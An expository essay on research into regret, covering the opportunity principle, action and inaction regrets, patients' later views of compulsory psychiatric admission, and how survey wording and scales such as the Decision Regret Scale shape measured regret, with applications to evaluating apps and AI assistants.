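The student who let an AI tutor do her exercises regretted a mistake she could still correct. According to the opportunity principle, many strong regrets are like hers, because people regret most where they see the most opportunity to have acted differently or to put things right. If that is correct, the strength of someone's regret depends on how many options they see as well as how much they lost.

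### A ranking with education at the top

In *What We Regret Most . . . and Why*, Roese and Summerville (2005) pooled eleven datasets from studies published between 1989 and 2003 and sorted some 4,000 regrets, from about 3,000 people, into twelve parts of life. Education was the most common, with 32% of regrets. People wished they had stayed at school, studied harder or taken another degree. Career followed with 22%, then romance with 15% and parenting with 10%. Health accounted for only 1.5%, although losing one's health is presumably worse for most people than missing out on a course.

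Roese and Summerville explain this order by how much opportunity people still have to change things. An American adult can nearly always go back to school, so someone who regrets their education can still do something about it. People tend to make peace with what they can't change, as in the poster study, and regret can help them correct a mistake only while they still have the chance. In a blackjack experiment that Roese and Summerville cite, players who were going to play another round thought more about how they might have done better.

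To test the principle, they asked 121 students to pick the parts of life in which they had the most and the least opportunity. The students thought of a regret from each part and rated its intensity from 1 to 9. The regrets averaged 4.68 in the high-opportunity parts and 4.16 in the low-opportunity parts. The difference is small, though one this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Students also considered the high-opportunity parts more important, and importance predicted the intensity of regret somewhat better than opportunity did.

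Another 34 students each described one vivid regret. These regrets tended to fall in the areas of life where the larger group saw the most opportunity, but the match was loose. Romance produced the most regrets (27%), yet only 7% of the larger group picked it as their area of most opportunity. Career was one of the two areas students most often picked as offering them the least opportunity, yet it comes second in the pooled ranking of regrets. Working adults may see more room to change their careers than students do, but nobody asked the people in the pooled studies how much opportunity they saw.

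Roese and Summerville also tried to change how much opportunity people saw. In two experiments, students read arguments that people like them had a lot of control, or very little, over things such as meeting new friends. The arguments changed how much opportunity the students saw but had no consistent effect on their regret, and a third experiment using another method also found no effect. Roese and Summerville conclude that opportunity matters soon after a bad outcome, when people either begin to make peace with it or keep looking for a way to fix it. A less favourable interpretation is that opportunity often accompanies regret without doing much to cause it.

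### Regretting what is gone for good

Denise Beike, Keith Markman and Figen Karadogan argued almost the opposite in *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* (2009). Their lost opportunity principle holds that people mostly regret chances they no longer have. People who can still act can imagine a better result, which gives them hope and reduces their regret, while those whose chance has gone can't change the result and find it hard to put the matter behind them.

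Suppose a woman wishes she had trained as a doctor. If Roese and Summerville are right, she should regret not doing so more at twenty-five, when medical school is still possible, than at sixty. The rival account predicts the opposite. The poster study favours the first prediction, but giving up a poster is a trivial loss, and people may find it much harder to talk themselves out of wanting a different career.

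Morrison and Roese (2011) later interviewed a random sample of Americans and found that their regrets more often concerned things they could no longer fix. This seems to support Beike and her colleagues. But most of the chances a person ever had are gone by middle age, so most regrets could be about lost chances even if regrets people can still fix hurt more. In Kellogg Insight's *The Biggest Regret of All* (2012), Morrison and Roese still maintain that regret is more intense when people have a chance to reverse the decision.

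The two sides may also have been studying regret at different stages. *The rush of regret* followed people's fresh regrets over time. It found that having a future opportunity had one effect on how severe a regret was at first and a different effect on how it changed afterwards, so it proposed a "dynamic" opportunity principle. It also found that immediate regrets didn't follow the patterns that earlier researchers had found by asking people to look back.

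### How the sample and the question changed the order

Morrison and Roese's survey produced a different ranking, with romance first. They telephoned 207 women and 163 men across the United States, aged 19 to 103 according to Time's *Survey*, and asked each person to describe one significant regret in detail.

| | Pooled studies | Students | National survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 14.8% | 26.7% | 18.1% |
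| Family | 2.3% | 3.3% | 15.9% |
| Education | 32.2% | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| Career | 22.3% | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| Finance | 2.5% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Parenting | 10.2% | 0% | 9.0% |

In a sample of 370, romance led family by only about eight people and education by fewer than twenty, so another survey could easily rank the top three differently. But education's fall from 32% to 13% is much too large to be due to sampling chance.

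Part of the reason is who took part. About three fifths of the people in the pooled data were either women who had contacted the University of Michigan Women's Center (1,145) or elderly people whom a psychologist had selected in childhood for their high intelligence (720). Unsurprisingly, these groups thought a lot about education. In a sample of only 80 adults from a driving licence database, romance came first with 41%.

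The options people were given also affected the pooled ranking. The Michigan women could choose only from education, career, romance and parenting, which are the top four areas in that ranking. Without those women, education would still come first, at about 31%, but parenting would fall from 10% to about 6%. Regrets about parents and siblings hardly appear in the ranking, partly because the women could not choose them.

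The studies didn't all ask about regret. One team asked people what they might do differently if they could live their lives again. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, point out that someone could answer that they would have bought Apple shares in the late 1970s, yet not blame themselves for not doing so. Morrison and Roese asked for a significant incident, which probably brings a break-up to mind more readily than four years of half-hearted studying. The students who described a vivid regret also mentioned romance most often.

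The order of regrets also varied with people's circumstances. The Kellogg School of Management reports that people in the national survey with little education tended to regret not having more, while highly educated people had the most regrets about their careers. The opportunity principle can explain the career regrets, since a degree gives people more jobs to choose from. It is less obvious why people with the least education would see the most opportunity in education. They may simply regret what they lost by leaving school.

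### Why regret can't rank harms

A company with several products might want to fix the one that users regret most. Suppose it offers a language tutor and a pension adviser, and that regret depends equally on how much people lost and how much room they see to act, with both scored from 0 to 10:

regret = (loss + opportunity) ÷ 2

| | Loss | Opportunity | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tutor | 2 | 8 | 5 |
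| Pension adviser | 6 | 0 | 3 |

People who neglected their Spanish keep reproaching themselves because they can still start again, while those who locked their savings into a bad pension have had to accept it. If the company went by regret, it would work on the Spanish tutor, even though the pension adviser did its users three times as much harm.

The real relationship is unlikely to be this simple, and the students' ratings suggest that opportunity has a much smaller effect. If the lost opportunity principle is right, the error is in the opposite direction, and people will regret the pension more than the loss alone would justify. In both cases, the company needs to know how much opportunity people think they have before it can interpret their regret. Comparing two versions of the same language tutor is safer because users of both usually have about the same opportunity to catch up.

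### Things done and things left undone

In a telephone survey by Gilovich and Medvec, 75% of 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, said that when they looked back on their lives, they regretted things they hadn't done more than things they had. Yet people usually expect an action that turns out badly to cause more regret than a failure to act with an equally bad result, particularly if the action departed from a default.

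These people may have regretted inaction more only because they had more missed chances to add up. To check, Gilovich and Medvec asked 30 adults in Chicago to compare their greatest regret about something they had done with their greatest regret about something they had not done, and 70% still regretted the inaction more. They then asked 77 people, including retired professors, nursing home residents, students and university staff, to describe their biggest regrets in their own words. Excluding a few about events outside anyone's control, 63% of the regrets were about failures to act.

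In the last of their studies, 32 people thought of the action and the inaction they most regretted from the past week, and then from their whole lives. 53% regretted the action more than the inaction for the past week, compared with 16% for their whole lives.

Gilovich and Medvec think this change has several causes, which they discuss further in *The Experience of Regret* (1995). One is that people do more to repair the actions they regret than the inactions. Someone who marries the wrong person can get divorced, but someone who never asked a colleague out usually still doesn't ask. In another of their studies, 65% of people said they had changed more in their lives because of their most regretted action than because of their most regretted inaction. Another cause is that people work harder to make peace with what they did than with what they didn't do, and can often find something good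 that came of it.

Failures to act become harder to excuse over time. The fear that stopped someone from acting fades, and she wonders why she didn't at least try. Former Cornell students who had been out for an average of three and a half years thought an extra course would have cut into their sleep and social life less than current students thought it would. People can also imagine ever greater benefits from an action they didn't take, whereas the harm from a bad action is limited to what happened. An ambition such as learning French is never quite over, so things keep reminding people of it.

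Whether a regret is about acting or not acting depends partly on how the person describes it. A man who regrets joining the navy could equally say he regrets not going to university. For example, in *Life satisfaction, regret, and death reflection among older adults in Turkey* (2026), researchers asked older people what they wished they had not done or experienced, and more than half talked about missed opportunities. One woman wished she hadn't married early and had continued her education. Many blamed family pressure or early marriage for ending their schooling, so they seem to have regretted something they had little choice about.

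In Gilovich and Medvec's interviews, people mentioned 15 regrets about not spending enough time with friends and relatives, but only 4 about spending time badly. Nobody regretted the time they had put into a hobby, but 11 regrets were about interests people had never pursued. A man who spent most of his thirties on a video app may therefore say that he wishes he had seen more of his brother, and never mention the app. If the company asked him years later whether he regretted using it, it would then find no regret about its product, even if the app was the reason he didn't visit.

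### Does the pattern hold up?

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that regret shifts from actions towards inactions over time, but not that inactions dominate people's lifetime regrets. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) used 2,600 responses from visitors to a Chicago science museum. Each visitor filled in a card with one regretted action and one regretted inaction, either from the last few days or from their life so far, and hung it on a peg to show which they regretted more.

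| | Regretted the action more | Regretted the inaction more |
|---|---|---|
| Past week, 1994 | 53% | 47% |
| Last few days, 2023 | 58% | 42% |
| Whole life, 1994 | 16% | 84% |
| Whole life, 2023 | 51% | 49% |

The shift was real but small, and most of the 1994 result disappeared. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many of the visitors were children, who have had little time to accumulate regrets. This fits a footnote in the 1994 paper saying that school students were evenly divided between the two kinds of regret. It also fits a survey of 4,489 Americans by the writer Daniel Pink. *Why missed opportunities haunt us* reports that 20-year-olds in his survey had about equal numbers of each kind, while regrets about inaction were more common among older people. But the original study had only 32 participants, so its 84% may have been partly due to chance.

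Yeung and Feldman (2022) repeated four of the original studies. According to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a database of replications, three succeeded, with weaker effects. The fourth failed. It compared regrets from the past week with regrets from a whole life, a comparison the museum later repeated. People in Morrison and Roese's survey were also evenly divided between regretting actions and regretting inactions, although they tended to hold on to regrets about inaction for longer.

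### Hot and wistful regret

Even if people name more missed chances late in life, those regrets may not hurt much. Daniel Kahneman argued that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful, like an old man's thoughts about the girl he never spoke to. Gilovich and Medvec thought such regrets could be painful.

Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman settled part of their dispute by running studies together. *Varieties of regret* reports that regretted actions mainly produced "hot" emotions such as anger. Regretted inactions produced wistfulness, as Kahneman had said, but some also produced despair. So of two people who both tick "I regret it", one may be enjoying a little nostalgia while the other feels that she has wasted her life. A survey meant to measure harm should therefore ask people which emotions their regret involves.

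Shai Davidai and Thomas Gilovich (2018) distinguish between the person someone would like to be (the ideal self) and the person they feel they should be (the ought self). Poly.Land's *What Sorts of Things Do People Regret Most* (2020) links the ideal self to what people admire in others, and the ought self to what others have criticised them for. Davidai and Gilovich found that people's most lasting regrets tend to be about failing to become their ideal selves, which may help explain which missed chances people continue to regret. They think this is partly because people act sooner on a neglected duty, such as an unpaid debt, than on a neglected dream.

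That could make some regrets a poor guide to welfare. Someone who dreamed of being a concert pianist and became a contented teacher may always regret not becoming a pianist. Her regret shows that she once wanted a different career, and perhaps still does. A desire theorist can say that this unfulfilled desire made her life go worse, but her regret doesn't show that she would have been happier as a pianist.

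### Regretting too much self-control

Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that people regret giving in to temptation mainly in the short run, and that as time passes people increasingly regret having been too sensible. Their term for excessive farsightedness, "hyperopia", is the medical word for long sight.

In Keinan and Kivetz's earlier working paper of the same title, 63 people in an airport and a park recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Some thought of a choice from the previous week, and others of one from at least five years earlier. Their average regret, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

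| | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

People felt less guilty about old pleasures than about recent ones, and they felt they had missed out more when they had chosen work long ago than when they had chosen it recently. Changes in these two feelings statistically accounted for most of the change in regret.

The figures for recent choices, 2.0 and 2.2, are too close to show much. A study of 69 university students gives better evidence of early regret. Students who thought about the winter break that had ended a week before mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more. Those who thought about the previous year's break mostly wished they had travelled, spent or enjoyed themselves more. Regret at not having had more fun was stronger still among 24 alumni at a reunion, who were looking back on breaks from forty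 years before.

None of these studies followed the same choice over time. People asked for an example from five years ago probably remembered an unusual one, such as missing a wedding for work, while those asked about last week may have recalled an ordinary one. The alumni also knew how their careers had turned out, and people whose lives went badly after college may be less likely to attend a reunion. Alumni who had done well could more easily wish they had studied less.

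Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020) argue in *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure* that choosing pleasure is a failure of self-control only if the person goes against a long-term goal and expects to regret it. By this standard, a woman who eats cake at a party she has looked forward to has not failed at self-control, but someone who watches videos until 2 a.m. after promising herself an early night probably has.

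The findings also don't imply that people will later be glad of every evening they spent on their phones. The pleasures people regretted missing in these studies were memorable ones, such as travel and celebrations. Keinan and Kivetz also accept that smokers and compulsive shoppers are likely to regret what they did. Surveys of regretted phone sessions are needed to find out whether people look back on an hour of scrolling more as they do on travel or on smoking.

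A company could use these findings to sell people things that do them no good, by prompting them to think about the distant future or long-term regret. In an experiment described in Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed*, people chose between five dollars and a box of chocolate truffles, and those prompted to think about the distant future were more likely to take the truffles. In Keinan and Kivetz (2008), *Remedying Hyperopia*, thinking about long-term regret also led shoppers at a mall to spend more.

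Suppose an AI assistant advises a woman to go to a friend's farewell party instead of finishing a report. The next day she is tired, her manager is annoyed, and she regrets going. Ten years later, she has forgotten the report, the friend lives in another country, and she is very glad she went. Her answer changed because she couldn't know the next day how much she would value the memory, and after ten years she hardly remembers the tiredness or her manager's annoyance. If the company that makes the assistant asks her only the next day, the assistant will learn to recommend finishing the report, though it would learn to recommend the party if the company could wait ten years to ask.

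## Psychiatric patients asked later about compulsory admission

Psychiatric patients whom doctors detain in hospital don't choose to be there, unlike the woman who chose to go to the farewell party. Strictly speaking, they can't regret a decision they didn't make, but they can say whether it was right, and researchers have later asked thousands of them. There are few other situations in which someone overrules an adult for their own good and a researcher later finds out what that adult thinks of it.

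### The "thank you" theory

Alan Stone set out his "thank you" theory of compulsory admission in a 1975 book on mental health law. According to Peele's review, *Mental Health and Law* (1976), the test is whether a patient who had recovered their rationality would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will."

The test is about what a patient would say, not always what a particular patient does say. Robitscher, another reviewer, quotes a version based on whether a reasonable person with the patient's illness would give up some freedom, in that particular institution, for treatment with a known range of results. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal the patient was not competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. He thought the prospect of benefit should justify detention, and wanted to leave dangerous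 behaviour to the criminal law.

One ungrateful patient therefore doesn't refute the theory, but if most patients were ungrateful, it would be hard to keep assuming that a reasonable person would have said thank you.

### A month after leaving hospital

The early evidence was weak. In 1983, Kane and colleagues reported that patients viewed their detention more favorably shortly before discharge than on arrival, but they had re-interviewed only 35 patients, chosen because they objected strongly. Extreme answers tend to become milder when a question is repeated, even if nothing has happened in between. Five years later, Beck and Golowka re-interviewed 60 of 104 patients. Many said treatment had helped, but the researchers had been more likely to reach patients who did well.

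Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, used a larger sample and waited until patients had gone home. They interviewed 433 people within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. About a third had been detained, and the rest were voluntary patients. The researchers interviewed 270 of them again roughly a month after discharge, and 262 said in both interviews whether they had needed to be in hospital.

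| | Later said they had needed it | Later said they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Said at admission that they needed it | 189 | 9 |
| Said at admission that they did not | 33 | 31 |

About half (52%) of the patients who had denied needing hospital later said they had needed it, while 5% of those who had accepted the need later denied it. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the second group was three times as large. Counted as patients, 33 moved towards accepting the need and 9 moved away from it. If the changes came only from slightly careless answers, about as many patients would have moved each way, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The share who said they had needed hospital rose from 76% to 85%.

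Gardner and colleagues also asked patients how much coercion they had felt, how fairly others had treated them and how they felt about being admitted. None of these answers became more favourable, and patients who came to think they had needed hospital did not, on the whole, come to feel less pushed into it. This makes it less likely that patients changed their minds about needing hospital just because they were in a better mood, since a better mood would probably have improved the other answers too.

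The 52% also overstates support for the "thank you" theory, since it includes voluntary patients. Among detained patients who had said they didn't need hospital, 61% still said so after going home. Gardner and colleagues think the theory's name is somewhat misleading, because they found little sign of gratitude even among patients who later accepted that they had needed treatment.

*Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports a similar gap in South Africa. Two thirds of detained patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been there. A researcher would therefore have reported a success only by asking about need instead of gladness.

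### A year later, and in eleven countries

Katsakou and Priebe (2006), in *Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission*, reviewed 18 studies and found that between 33% and 81% of detained patients later thought their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. The studies used different questions and follow-up intervals, so the range is weak evidence about any one hospital.

Researchers in England identified 1,570 patients detained in 22 hospitals between 2003 and 2005. They interviewed 778 of them in the first week and 396 of those again a year later. Patients rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). At the one-year interview, 40% gave a score above 5, which the researchers counted as approval.

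A score of exactly 5 therefore counted as disapproval. When researchers used the same scale and cut-off in 11 European countries, 12% of patients chose 5 after a month. They made up more than a quarter of the 45% counted as thinking their admission was wrong.

The European researchers asked detained patients the question one month and three months after admission. The table shows the percentage who approved and, in brackets, the number who answered, for six of the countries and for all eleven combined.

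| | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 71% (112) | 86% (102) |
| Germany | 64% (118) | 70% (105) |
| Sweden | 58% (59) | 46% (54) |
| Poland | 49% (138) | 61% (137) |
| England | 47% (176) | 54% (175) |
| Lithuania | 39% (66) | 51% (45) |
| All eleven countries | 55% (1,732) | 63% (1,497) |

Approval was highest in Italy after both one month and three months. It was lowest in Lithuania after one month and in Sweden after three. Differences in patients' sex, diagnosis and initial symptoms did not explain the variation between countries. Differences in laws, hospitals or how people use rating scales might explain it, but each country contributed only one to five hospitals, too few to tell.

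### The patients nobody reached

The rise from 55% to 63% looks like people coming round as they recovered. It could also have happened because people who disapproved stopped answering. About 953 patients approved after a month. Suppose that none of them changed their minds, and that the 235 people missing from the later total had all disapproved. Approval after three months would then have been

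953 ÷ 1,497 ≈ 64%

which is slightly more than the researchers found. That is an extreme assumption, and the Polish figures count against it. Almost as many patients answered there the second time as the first, and approval still rose by 12 percentage points, so some of them must really have changed their minds.

The English figure of 40% is more vulnerable to bias from dropout. If the 382 patients who dropped out during the year approved only half as often as those who stayed, the figure for all 778 would be about 30%. Patients' ratings of their treatment in the first week are somewhat reassuring. Those who stayed in the study had given it an average of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for everyone interviewed, so those who dropped out had not started out unhappier. But these ratings don't cover the 792 patients whom the researchers never interviewed.

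Only half of the eligible patients in the European study took part. Staff judged 771 too unwell, 728 had left or absconded, and 826 refused. Patients who are furious about being detained may well refuse to discuss it with a researcher, and leaving them out would make the approval rate higher.

### Approving while still a patient

Some patients may say they approve of their admission because they want to go home. Half of the European patients were still in hospital after a month, and they could reasonably have thought that agreeing with the doctors would shorten their stay. If this were the main reason, approval should fall once people leave. In Europe approval rose, although only 14% of patients were still in hospital after three months.

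*Peoples perception of their involuntary admission at one year followup* reports that in Ireland the share of patients who said their admission had been necessary fell from 72% before discharge to 60% a year later. More than a third changed their view, mostly to a more negative one. The researchers reached 84% of the people they were looking for, so dropout is a less likely explanation here. Patients may have been franker at home, but they had also had a year to find out what harm the admission had done them. For a quarter of them, it was still damaging their relationship with a family member.

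A patient who is still very ill may also be unable to judge. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London therefore assessed whether patients had the mental capacity to decide about their own treatment. About a month after admission, they followed up 94 people who had lacked capacity when admitted, some of them detained and some not. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said doctors had made the right decisions for them. Of the 49 who had not regained it but could answer, 20 (41%) said the same.

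The 83% covers only patients judged able to think clearly, and the assessment used to judge this tended to exclude people who disapproved. It included whether patients appreciated that they were ill and what treatment could do for them. Someone who still insisted that he had never been ill was more likely both to fail it and to say that the doctors had been wrong. The patients who passed were also the ones who had got better, so the 83% leaves out most of the people for whom a month of treatment had not worked. Of everyone who answered, 49 of 84 (58%) approved.

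### Did approval agree with other outcomes?

Katsakou and Priebe found that patients whose symptoms improved more tended to look back more favourably on their admission, which is the best sign that these answers reflect something real. Most detained patients improve, although Kallert, Katsakou and Adamowski describe the average improvement in symptoms as "significant but limited".

However, some patients who improved after being detained would have recovered anyway, and they might still credit the hospital. To find out how many, researchers would need similar patients who weren't detained, but it would be hard to justify choosing at random who goes to hospital. Comparing detained patients with voluntary ones doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups are likely to differ to begin with. CRD, a British centre that appraises medical reviews, summarised one that found higher suicide rates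 and worse social functioning after compulsory admission than after voluntary admission, but CRD could not judge how reliable the findings were.

The English researchers also tracked compulsory readmission, which didn't depend on what patients said. Within a year, hospitals had again detained 15% of the original 1,570 patients. For each extra point out of 10 in patients' satisfaction with their treatment in the first week, the rate of compulsory readmission was about 7% lower and the odds of later approval were about 27% higher.

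This doesn't show that approval and readmission were closely related, because two things can both be related to a third without being closely related to each other. The researchers did not report whether the patients who approved were the ones who stayed out of hospital, but the match can't have been close. If about 15% of the people interviewed after a year had been detained again, and all of them disapproved, about 45% of those interviewed would still have neither approved nor been detained again.

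Readmission is a rough measure too. Patients who lived alone were less likely to be readmitted, perhaps only because nobody noticed when they relapsed. In England they were more likely to approve of their admission, but in the European study they were less likely to, so the link between living alone and approval doesn't seem stable.

### Needing help but not force

Several researchers from the English study also interviewed detained patients at length about why they thought their admission had been right or wrong. Most said they had been unwell beforehand, including many who objected to what followed. Those who approved often said they couldn't recognise their illness at the time, and some thought they would have left if the law had let them. A schoolteacher was glad because she believed she would otherwise have lost her job. Those who disapproved tended to think something milder would have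 worked, such as a nurse visiting twice a day. A third group thought they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented something worse, but that a short voluntary stay or care at home might have worked just as well.

Patients' later views seem to depend on how the hospital treats them as well as on whether it detains them. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that after three months, 58% of patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the others. The study covers ten European countries and probably includes many of the same patients as the larger study. Staff may have forced medication mainly on people who were already more opposed to being there, so the force itself may not explain the whole difference. In a Swedish study described in *Coercion in psychiatric care*,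 51% of detained patients said they had been violated as a person during their care, but so did 38% of voluntary patients.

People treated for eating disorders are similarly divided. In *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, a 2026 interview study, patients had a poor opinion of inpatient treatment overall, but many later acknowledged that it had been necessary, particularly for getting them properly nourished.

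These answers are consistent if patients are comparing their admission with different alternatives. Suppose a woman's welfare over the following months would be 2 out of 10 with no treatment, 6 after a compulsory admission and 7 with a nurse visiting her at home. Admission would leave her 4 points better off than no treatment would, but 1 point worse off than the visits would. She can truthfully say that she needed help and that detaining her was wrong. If a researcher asks only whether the admission was "right", she has to choose one comparison, and the researcher can't tell from her answer which one she chose.

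She could be mistaken about the visits, since she never had them and, in the state she was in, might not have opened the door to the nurse. Her answer is good evidence that she resents having been detained, but much weaker evidence that the visits would have been enough. Users locked out of an app at midnight would give equally mixed answers if they needed the sleep but thought a reminder would have sent them to bed.

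## How wording, scale and timing change the answer

Researchers found more or less approval among detained patients depending partly on which question they asked. A company that surveys users about an app has the same problem and can choose from more questions.

### Five questions about one evening

Suppose a man spends an hour with an AI assistant writing to his landlord about a broken boiler, and misses a football match he wanted to watch. The landlord repairs the boiler. A week later, he could truthfully answer five common survey questions like this:

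| Question | His answer | What the question assumes | What else can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you regret it? | No | He chose to do it | Coping, or not wanting to admit a mistake |
| Was it worth your time? | Yes | Time was the main cost | Ideas about how a sensible adult spends an evening |
| Would you do it again? | No, the boiler works now | The same need could come up again | Whether he still has the problem |
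| Are you glad you did? | Yes | There may be something to be glad of | Attachment to the result, or a habit of agreeing |
| Would you have preferred to do something else? | Yes, watch the match | He has an alternative in mind | How good he imagines the alternative would have been |

Three of these answers favour the assistant and two don't, although they all describe the same hour.

Asking about regret works badly when people don't feel they chose anything. A woman whose app kept starting the next video may not see the last forty minutes as her decision. Asking whether something was worth the time requires people to judge how long it took, but they tend to neglect duration when they look back.

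"Would you do it again?" is ambiguous because it could mean knowing only what you knew then or knowing what you know now. Someone who sold shares the day before the price doubled might say yes to the first and no to the second. Asking whether the user would have preferred something else comes closest to asking about benefit, since benefit is a comparison, but the user has to guess how the alternative would have gone.

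### Scoring the Decision Regret Scale

Researchers can reduce their dependence on one wording by asking several questions and averaging the answers. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, did this for medical decisions. Patients think of a particular decision and respond to five statements, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Two of the statements are unfavourable, so the researcher reverses those answers, turning a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2. One patient's answers might be:

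| Statement | Answer | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 2 | 2 |
| I regret the choice that was made | 5 | 1 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | 3 | 3 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 4 | 2 |
| The decision was a wise one | 2 | 2 |

The reversed answers average 2, and the score is

(2 − 1) × 25 = 25

on a scale from 0 (no regret) to 100. The scoring instructions in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, part of a library of research questionnaires, leave out the reversal and the averaging. Anyone who followed them literally would give this patient 275.

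The five statements are about different things. "Right" could describe either the decision or its result. The second leaves out who made the choice, so a patient can agree with it while blaming the doctor. The third is ambiguous in the same way as "would you do it again?". The fourth is about the outcome, and someone who suffered only a little harm should disagree with it. "Wise" is mainly about how the patient decided. A patient who chose sensibly but was unlucky could therefore get the same middling score as one who chose carelessly but was lucky.

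### How much the wording matters

*Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?* reports regret scores for 136 people who had injections because their vocal folds didn't close properly. Each statement on the scale was scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more regret. The average was 15.1 for whether they would make the same choice again, 11.0 for whether the choice was wise, 9.7 for whether it was right, 8.3 for whether it did harm and 6.6 for whether they regretted it. A clinic that asked only whether patients would make the same choice again would have found more than twice as much regret as one that asked only whether they regretted it.

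The statements differ in content as well as tone, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of positive or negative framing. Some patients may have been satisfied but unwilling to have another needle in the throat. The gap between statements can also be smaller. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) reports results on the scale from 258 patients of Canadian family doctors, and the averages for the five statements ranged only from 10.4 to 13.6.

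Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. According to *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022), the scale includes two unfavourable statements to counter this bias. They counter it only partly. Someone who answers "agree" to everything gets 2, 4, 2, 4 and 2 after the unfavourable items are reversed, for an average of 2.8 and a score of 45. If all five statements were favourable, the same person would score 25. Mixing the statements makes a careless respondent look regretful, but also easy to identify, because they have agreed both that the decision was right and that they regret it.

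Agreement bias can't explain why the throat patients reported less regret on the two unfavourable statements, because agreeing with everything would have produced more regret on them.

Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones, as they did when students predicted how happy a prize would make them. In the Monty Hall study described earlier, Buchanan and colleagues asked one group to predict their regret before playing. After losing, that group reported an average regret of 4.01 out of 7, compared with 3.52 in a group that had made no prediction. Making a prediction may have led people to report more regret, but the researchers recruited the second group separately and didn't test the difference. A rough calculation puts it just short of conventional statistical significance.

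### Scores that cluster near zero

Brehaut and colleagues tested the scale on four groups of patients who had faced different medical decisions. Answers to the five statements were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.81 and 0.92). Regret was lower among patients who were more satisfied with their decision (correlations from −0.40 to −0.60) and higher among those who had been more unsure what to choose (0.31 to 0.52).

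Regret scores correlated only weakly with overall quality of life (about −0.26). For judging welfare, quality of life is a more useful comparison than satisfaction with the decision, which is itself a later judgement. In Becerra-Perez and colleagues' Canadian study, regret two weeks after the appointment had no reliable link to physical or mental health, but it was associated with having felt unsure at the appointment. Of the 50 patients who had been most unsure, 22% had moderate or strong regret, compared with about 9% of the rest. These results suggest that the score partly reflects how people decided, which is useful for improving consultations but doesn't show who benefited from them.

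Most groups of patients score low on regret. Across 44 studies of real health decisions, the average score was 16.5. Two recent surveys found more regret: *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* and *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*. The second asked 1,373 Canadians about their most difficult decision.

| Patients | Average score | Scored exactly 0 | Scored above 25 |
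|---|---|---|---|
| Throat injections | 10.1 | 61% | 15% |
| Family doctors' patients | 11.7 | 43% | 12% |
| Radiotherapy | 23.6 | 27% | 39% |
| Chronic pain | 28.8 | 16% | 50% |

Asking people about their most difficult decision probably raised the scores in the last row. A company that asked each user about their worst session would also find more regret than one that asked about a session picked at random.

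When so many users score 0, the average can hide how badly a few were upset. If 90 out of 100 users of one service score 0 and the other 10 score 100, the average is 10. A service whose users all score 10 has the same average, but it has upset hardly anyone, while the first has seriously upset a tenth of its users.

Researchers haven't agreed on what score counts as a problem. Becerra-Perez and colleagues call scores from 5 to 25 "mild regret", but a patient who answers "agree" to every favourable statement and "disagree" to both unfavourable ones scores 25 without having expressed any regret. Patients can therefore look mildly regretful just because they avoid the word "strongly". This makes it risky to report that 57% of the Canadian patients had some regret.

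The scale can also fail in a new setting. In *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, a 2026 study, Cronbach's alpha was only 0.40, so the five answers weren't consistent enough with each other to give a reliable total. Diotaiuti and colleagues found that the scale worked well among more than 2,500 Italian students for everyday choices, such as watching a film or cleaning the house. But the students only imagined these choices, so we can't tell from the study how well the scale would work for an evening someone actually spent on an app.

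### Separating the feeling from the judgement

The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's web page *Decision Regret Scale* describes the scale as a measure of "distress or remorse", but none of the scale's five statements mentions distress.

*The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) describes a questionnaire that measures the feeling and the judgement separately. People rate ten statements from 1 to 7. Five are about feelings, such as "I feel like kicking myself", and five are about the decision, such as "Things would have gone better if I had chosen another option".

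The researchers asked 180 students to write about something they regretted and then answer the questions. Students who scored high on one half of the scale tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.67), but treating the halves as separate fitted the answers much better than treating them as one. General distress was weakly correlated with the feeling half (0.17) and not clearly correlated with the judgement half (0.07), though the difference between these two correlations could be due to chance.

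In the 2019 Monty Hall study, players who lost averaged 5.04 on the judgement half, which asked whether another choice would have been better, and 2.98 on the feeling half, which asked how they felt. A researcher who used only the judgement half would conclude that people had a lot of regret, rather than the fairly small amount suggested by the feeling half.

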